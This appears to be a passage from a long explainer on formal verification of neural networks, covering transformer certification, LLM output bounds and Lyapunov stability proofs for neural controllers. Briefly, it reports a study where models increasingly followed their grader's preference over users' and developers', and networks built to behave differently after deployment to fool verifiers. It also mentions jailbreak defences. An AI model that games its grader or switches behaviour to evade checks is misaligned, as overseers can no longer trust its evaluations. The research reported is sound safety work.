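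Randomized smoothing avoids these problems because it only has to run the network, but its L_∞ guarantee shrinks as the number of input values grows. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a certified L_2 radius of 0.5 only guarantees protection against changes to every value of up to 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is about a third of one brightness step. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the guarantee also shrinks with other noise of the same general kind. Smoothing therefore can't give a useful L_∞ guarantee for a very large input.

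### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and represent each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In a step called attention, the network multiplies numbers from one token (the query) by numbers from another (the key) to get a score for each pair. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average information from the tokens. CROWN's pairs of lines were designed for functions of one number, but attention multiplies two numbers that both vary, and softmax depends on all the scores at once.

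Zhang and his coauthors took this on early. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues replaced the lines with planes. If q is at least q_L and k is at least k_L, then (q − q_L)(k − k_L) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L.

This yields a proof, in the same sense as CROWN's, that a small change to a word's embedding leaves the classification of a sentence unchanged. But the bound can be loose. When q and k both range from −1 to 1, it becomes qk ≥ −q − k − 1, which is exact at q = k = −1 but gives −3 at q = k = 1, where the product is 1.

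A mirror-image plane, qk ≥ q + k − 1, is exact at the opposite corner. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) choose between the two planes or blend them, and get tighter results on most of their 1,400 test problems. They tested sentiment classifiers no larger than TinyBERT, a compressed language model, and describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

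Bounds on softmax have also improved. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case when each score has its own range. The weighted average is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values get their maximum scores and all the others get their minimum. Once the tokens are sorted by value, only the cut-off between the two groups remains to be found, so K tokens need K + 1 checks instead of 2^K. On small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at a radius of 0.03, but with all ten digits the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

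Some of the difficulty seems unavoidable. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the many units that do this averaging, is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. He also shows that bounding one operation at a time inherently makes the bounds looser, much like the 2019 barrier for neurons. Treating a head as a whole gave bounds typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's or α-CROWN's on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. But these bounds cover separate heads, and a certificate for the model would have to combine them.

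Zhen Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a Munich group separate from Huan Zhang's, report some of the largest transformer certificates of 2026 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested whether small changes to the embeddings could alter the next token that GPT-2 small predicts. For 45 of 50 texts, they certified that no other token in the original top 20 could overtake the predicted one. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify 20 of the 50.

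These results are weaker than a proof. The method approximates the network by a linear function around the input, estimates the error from samples and doubles the estimate for safety. Attacks found no counterexample, but an error between the samples that exceeds the doubled estimate would invalidate a certificate. Running time also rises steeply with model size. Checking which token the heads in the second layer attend to most took about 22 seconds per text on GPT-2 small and about 2,700 seconds on a version with 355 million parameters.

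### What to prove about a language model

Even if verifiers could handle the largest language models, someone would still have to write the specification. The embedding changes that Zhen Zhang and colleagues allow are only 3–7% of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour. Changes that small cannot turn one sentence into another, so the certificate covers only the original sentence and embeddings that no text produces.

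A region could instead contain real alternatives. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, enclose each word and its synonyms in a single region, so that together the regions cover every combination of substitutions. They had to treat GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time. Such a change would be a fault in a sentiment classifier, but when a model is writing text, several next words may be equally good, so an unchanged output is often the wrong property to prove.

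Word lists do have one advantage over balls, since Ataei shows that the worst case for a single head is easy to compute exactly when each token may only take values from a list. For whole models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) finds that there is not yet an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes of meaning, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

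For now, it is more practical to verify a small filter in front of a large model. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, uses networks of about 4,000 parameters that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

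Some faults have nothing to do with altered inputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. A model like this could give the same answer throughout every ball checked and still pursue the wrong goal, much as the classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust even when it is wrong.

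Zhang's recent work on language models mostly does not try to prove anything about their behaviour. In *Steering Away from Harm* (2025), Wang, Wang and Zhang defend models that read both images and text. They identify directions in the model's internal activity that go with harmful answers, and remove them while the model runs. The evidence comes from tests, in which attacks succeeded less often, including some of kinds that the team had not used to build the defence. A stronger attack could still get through. Zhang's co-written research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, also relies on testing.

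*SVIP: Towards Verifiable Inference of Open-source Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang coauthored, presents a way to check which model a provider ran. A customer who pays for a large model might secretly get a cheaper one. Under SVIP, the provider must return some of the model's internal numbers with its answer, and a small trained network uses a secret to check them. The assurance is statistical. In the team's experiments, the rates of accusing an honest provider and of clearing a dishonest one both stayed below 5%. A provider that passes has probably run the right model, but that model may still give harmful answers.

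Other researchers do offer guarantees about what a language model writes, but they bound how likely an output is instead of proving that it can never occur. BEAVER, which Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues introduced in *BEAVER: An Efficient Deterministic LLM Verifier* (2025), bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule must be one that later words cannot repair once it is broken, such as never printing an email address. BEAVER explores possible answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. If finished answers that obey the rule account for 70% of the probability and openings that already break it account for 20%, the true figure must lie between 70% and 80%, and further exploration narrows the range. These bounds are proven, but they cover only one prompt and require access to the model's token probabilities.

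*Lumos: Let there be Language Model System Certification* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers many prompts, but its guarantees are statistical rather than certain. The user describes a distribution of prompts, and Lumos samples from it, grades the answers and computes a confidence interval. For example, if 100 random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. On questions about simulated driving, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave wrong or unsafe answers at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

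Both systems work by running the model, so they can handle far larger models than bound propagation can. Neither rules out a bad answer to a prompt that the user did not include. With Lumos, even if the model failed every time on a prompt inside the distribution, the estimate could barely change if that prompt were rare enough, and an attacker would look for such a prompt.

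## Proofs about controllers and power systems instead of image perturbations

Controllers are easier to verify than large language models, and it is easier to say what to prove about them. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. It can be very small. Zhang and his coauthors verified one with two layers of eight neurons that flies a simulated drone. Engineers also know what a controller should do, such as bring the drone to a steady hover.

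### One graph for the network and the machine

α,β-CROWN can bound any function that a user writes as a computation graph, a chart of simple operations in which each passes its result to the next. To check a controller, Li and colleagues join three parts into one graph: the network that chooses the action, the equations that give the machine's next state, and the requirement. The verifier then tries to prove that the output is positive for every state in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

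The box contains states that the machine may actually reach. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the assumption that an attacker makes only small L_p changes, which was the weak point of the image certificates.

Equations of motion contain sines, products and squares, so the verifier needs linear bounds for these too. Where a sine curve bends only downwards, the line between its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where the curve bends both ways, the verifier generally uses tangents for both the upper and lower bounds. It bounds products with the same planes it uses for attention in transformers.

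### Splitting functions that stay curved

Branch and bound works well on ReLU because one cut at zero leaves two straight pieces. A sine stays curved wherever the verifier cuts it, although straight lines fit shorter pieces more closely. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), including Zhang, address this in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, has to choose both which neuron to split and where to cut its range.

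GenBaB looks for the cut that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, is almost flat above 5, so on the range from −2 to 10, a cut at the midpoint, 4, leaves nearly the whole bend on one side. With the tightest lines, the total area is about 1.16 for a cut at 4 and 0.68 for a cut at 2. GenBaB computes good cuts for many ranges in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table took 112 seconds for the sine networks and is done only once per network.

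GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. A full calculation for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB reuses the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images, after removing those that basic CROWN could certify or an attack could break. On a small network with sine activations, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 4 of 100 images. Splitting at midpoints with an older rule for choosing neurons raised this to 9. The new rule raised it to 56, and the stored cuts raised it to 60. The gains were smaller on larger networks. With 500 neurons per layer instead of 100, GenBaB verified 22 images.

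### Power plants

The same paper applies GenBaB to AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each power plant should generate given the physics of the grid. A neural network can produce a plan from the expected demand, but the plan might break a physical limit. The benchmark tests whether the plan satisfies constraints on generation and power balance for every demand in a given range. The computational graph being verified therefore contains the grid equations as well as the network.

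An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22. α,β-CROWN proved 16 without any splitting and 21 when it used the new rule but split only ReLU neurons. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from splitting ReLU neurons, and splitting the curved functions as well proved only one more problem.

These proofs matter more to an engineer than a proof that an image label stays the same, because a violated power balance is itself a fault. They still concern a benchmark, and they cover only the constraints and demand ranges its designers specified.

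This approach does not require a neural network. A CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation, which began in August 2026, funds Zhang to use bound propagation in general solvers for nonlinear arithmetic. These solvers decide whether any numbers satisfy a given set of equations and inequalities. α,β-CROWN already has an interface for scripts written for dReal, one such solver, and users only have to change the line that loads the solver.

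### Proving that a machine settles at its target

The best-developed use of the verifier in control is to prove stability. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the state one step after x. The basic condition is

V(g(x)) < V(x)

for every state x other than the target. In practice, researchers usually require V to fall by at least a fixed share κ at each step, so that V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). V then shrinks towards zero, and the machine approaches its target. The verifier has to look only one step ahead, but the conclusion covers the machine's whole future.

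A machine with one state variable shows how this works. Let x be its distance from a target at 0, and let a controller add a push u at each step:

next state = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u.

Without a push, the machine moves further away every time. Suppose the controller is a network with two neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Then g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³. With V(x) = |x|,

V(g(x)) = (0.5 + 0.5x²) · |x|,

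which is smaller than |x| whenever x lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not 0. Starting at 0.8, the machine moves to 0.656 and then 0.469. Starting at 1.2, it moves to 1.464 and then 2.30, and never comes back.

A machine's region of attraction is the set of states from which it eventually reaches its target. Here that region runs from −1 to 1. If κ is 0.1, the proof covers only about −0.89 to 0.89, because V falls too slowly outside that range.

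Verifiers work on boxes, but a region of attraction can have any shape. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then looked for the largest region of the form V(x) < ρ that fitted inside it. In the example, this fails for the box from −2 to 2, because V rises at 1.5. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), again including Zhang, changed the condition. Every state in the box must now satisfy at least one of two statements:

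- V falls by the required share and the next state stays in the box.
- V(x) is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region that the proof covers.

With ρ = 0.89, the example passes on the whole box. The new condition can also certify a larger region in cases where the old one works. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a machine has two state variables that both shrink by 10% at each step, and the box is a square with sides of length 2. The old method certifies a circle of area 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

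### Why states near the target are difficult

V is zero at the target and cannot fall further, so the condition has no slack there and very little nearby. On a small piece of the box from −h to h, the best linear bounds allow |x| to be as low as 0 while |g(x)| is about h/2. The verifier can therefore only prove that V(x) − V(g(x)) is at least −h/2, although the true minimum is 0. Smaller pieces reduce this error, but never to zero while the target lies inside one of them.

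A cut exactly at the target solves the problem in this example. Between 0 and h, the absolute values disappear and x³ is at most h²x, so

0.9·V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ (0.4 − 0.5h²)x,

which is never negative if h is at most 0.89. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the target for this reason.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues also allows a tolerance of one millionth in its sample code. With κ = 0.1, this guarantees that V falls to about 0.00001, so the machine comes very close to the target but may not settle exactly on it. For machines that move continuously instead of in steps, they leave out a small region around the target and prove that the machine enters it in finite time.

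### What the verifier has proved about controllers

Yang and colleagues trained each controller together with its Lyapunov function. They used attacks to find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, trained on those states, and then ran α,β-CROWN to verify the controller. In the hardest cases, the controller had access to only part of the state, and a second network estimated the rest. They were the first to give formal stability proofs for neural controllers of this kind.

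Their hardest system was a drone that moves in a vertical plane and measures distances along six lidar rays. It has eight variables, four for its motion and four for the errors in its estimates. The box extends about 10 centimetres above and below the target height and 36 degrees to either side of level. The proof took 8.9 hours.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), another team that included Zhang, made such proofs faster in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their method, CT-BaB, trains on the verifier's bounds for small boxes of states instead of on single states. It splits any box it cannot yet verify, and after training, α,β-CROWN uses all the boxes as its starting point. The table compares the two methods by verification time and by the volume of the certified region. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because each system has its own variables.

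| System | Variables | Time, 2024 method | Region, 2024 method | Time, CT-BaB | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Vehicle following a path, looser steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum that measures only its angle | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Planar drone that sees its full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
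| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the lidar drone, CT-BaB certified a region 164 times larger by volume. With eight variables, that is equivalent to making the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The new region fills about 0.1% of the full box, as much as a box 43% as wide as the full one in every direction.

Certified training seems to have a better record here than in image classification, where it lowers clean accuracy. It made proofs faster and certified regions larger on every system that both methods handled. But these figures measure what the verifier can prove, not how smoothly or efficiently the controllers steer.

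Both teams name the number of state variables as the main limit. Halving a box along every dimension gives 256 pieces with eight variables and 4,096 with twelve. The verifier had to check 2.7 billion pieces for the lidar drone, and it did not finish in 12 hours without the boxes from training. A controller that steers from camera images would have thousands of inputs.

A stable controller can also be unsafe, since a drone could hit a wall on its way to a stable hover. Li and colleagues describe a separate safety proof that uses a barrier function, which is non-negative only in safe states. If the verifier can show that the machine never crosses the boundary, a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

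### Tests by other groups

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), a Stanford group, tested tools on a related task in *Closing the Loop*. The task is to prove that a machine reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states over a fixed number of steps. Errors in the bounds can build up from step to step, a problem that a Lyapunov proof avoids. Of the 12 standard problems the group used, eight have a true specification. CROWN-Reach, a tool built on α,β-CROWN, proved one of the eight, and the group's own tool, CLIPPER, proved six.

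The comparison may be unfair to CROWN-Reach, because the researchers had to adapt it from continuous motion to discrete steps. CLIPPER itself uses linear bound propagation and branch and bound, so its results also support Zhang's general approach. But neither tool could handle a drone with 12 state variables, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability "the central obstacle".

Another difficulty is that the 2024 method changes the controller during training until a proof succeeds, while a regulator would have to judge a manufacturer's finished product. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* by leaving the controller unchanged and training a second, reversible network that transforms the state space so that a region with a complicated shape becomes a box. α,β-CROWN then checks that no state in the box leaves it at the next step.

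Song and colleagues found a proven region for all 45 of their test systems, while a method adapted from Yang and colleagues' 2024 work found none. The comparison mostly shows that the 2024 method serves a different purpose. Song and colleagues' proof is also weaker, because a system can stay in a region without settling at a target.

Control engineers can already try the verifier. Zhang's group taught a tutorial on it at the 2026 American Control Conference, with demonstrations that participants could run. This makes the method available but does not show that any product is safer.

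### Errors in the model

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about the physical world are only as good as the model of it. In the example above, if the true coefficient is 2 instead of 1.5, the same controller gives a next state of x + 0.5x³, and the machine moves away from its target unless it starts there. The original certificate is still valid for the model with a coefficient of 1.5, but it doesn't apply to this machine.

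This objection applies to the controller papers. Yang and colleagues and the CT-BaB team both assume they know the equations of motion exactly. In the lidar experiments, only the starting state is uncertain, so the proof doesn't cover wind or sensor noise. The teams evaluated their controllers in simulation.

A partial answer is to include the uncertainty in the proof. Li and colleagues describe a version of the Lyapunov condition that treats the disturbance as an additional input and must hold for every disturbance within stated limits. Suppose the coefficient in the example could lie anywhere between 1.4 and 1.6. The controller still works, but the certified distance shrinks from about 0.89 to 0.77. An engineer can often measure such a range, which is easier than finding an exact value. But every additional input makes verification harder, and the proof does not apply to the real machine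 if the true value lies outside the range or the equations leave out something important.

The specification can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the code of an earlier method for an aircraft with six state variables. Its developers meant to skip only states where all six variables were within 0.1 of the target, but the code skipped every state where at least one variable was. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, this leaves out about 47% of the states instead of one in a million. After the developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded. CT-BaB later produced a verified controller for this aircraft.

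### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

A verifier's mistakes are hard to notice because difficult problems usually have no known answer, but attacks sometimes reveal them. For one digit-classification network, Shi and colleagues noticed that a rival verifier's published result was 96 of 100 images proved robust, although attacks had shown that at most 92 could be.

*SoundnessBench*, which Zhang co-wrote, includes planted counterexamples that make such errors easier to find. Kaulen and colleagues report that the version for the 2025 competition used only a simple network, in which values pass from each layer to the next. The 2026 version added a residual network, in which some values skip over layers. But Ladner and colleagues list only ReLU and standard layers among its operations, so it doesn't test the bounds for sines and products that proofs about controllers depend on.

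Rounding can also cause worse problems than pushing a near-zero bound across zero, because the result of a calculation can depend on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. A network could use such a sum to switch between two behaviours.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The networks detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently after deployment. They misled every verifier tested. Szász and colleagues also argue that a verifier would need much more computation to cover everything the deployed arithmetic might do.

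An honest developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident. But a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer has less reason to rule one out, so the regulator would need to check the network on the hardware and software that will run it.
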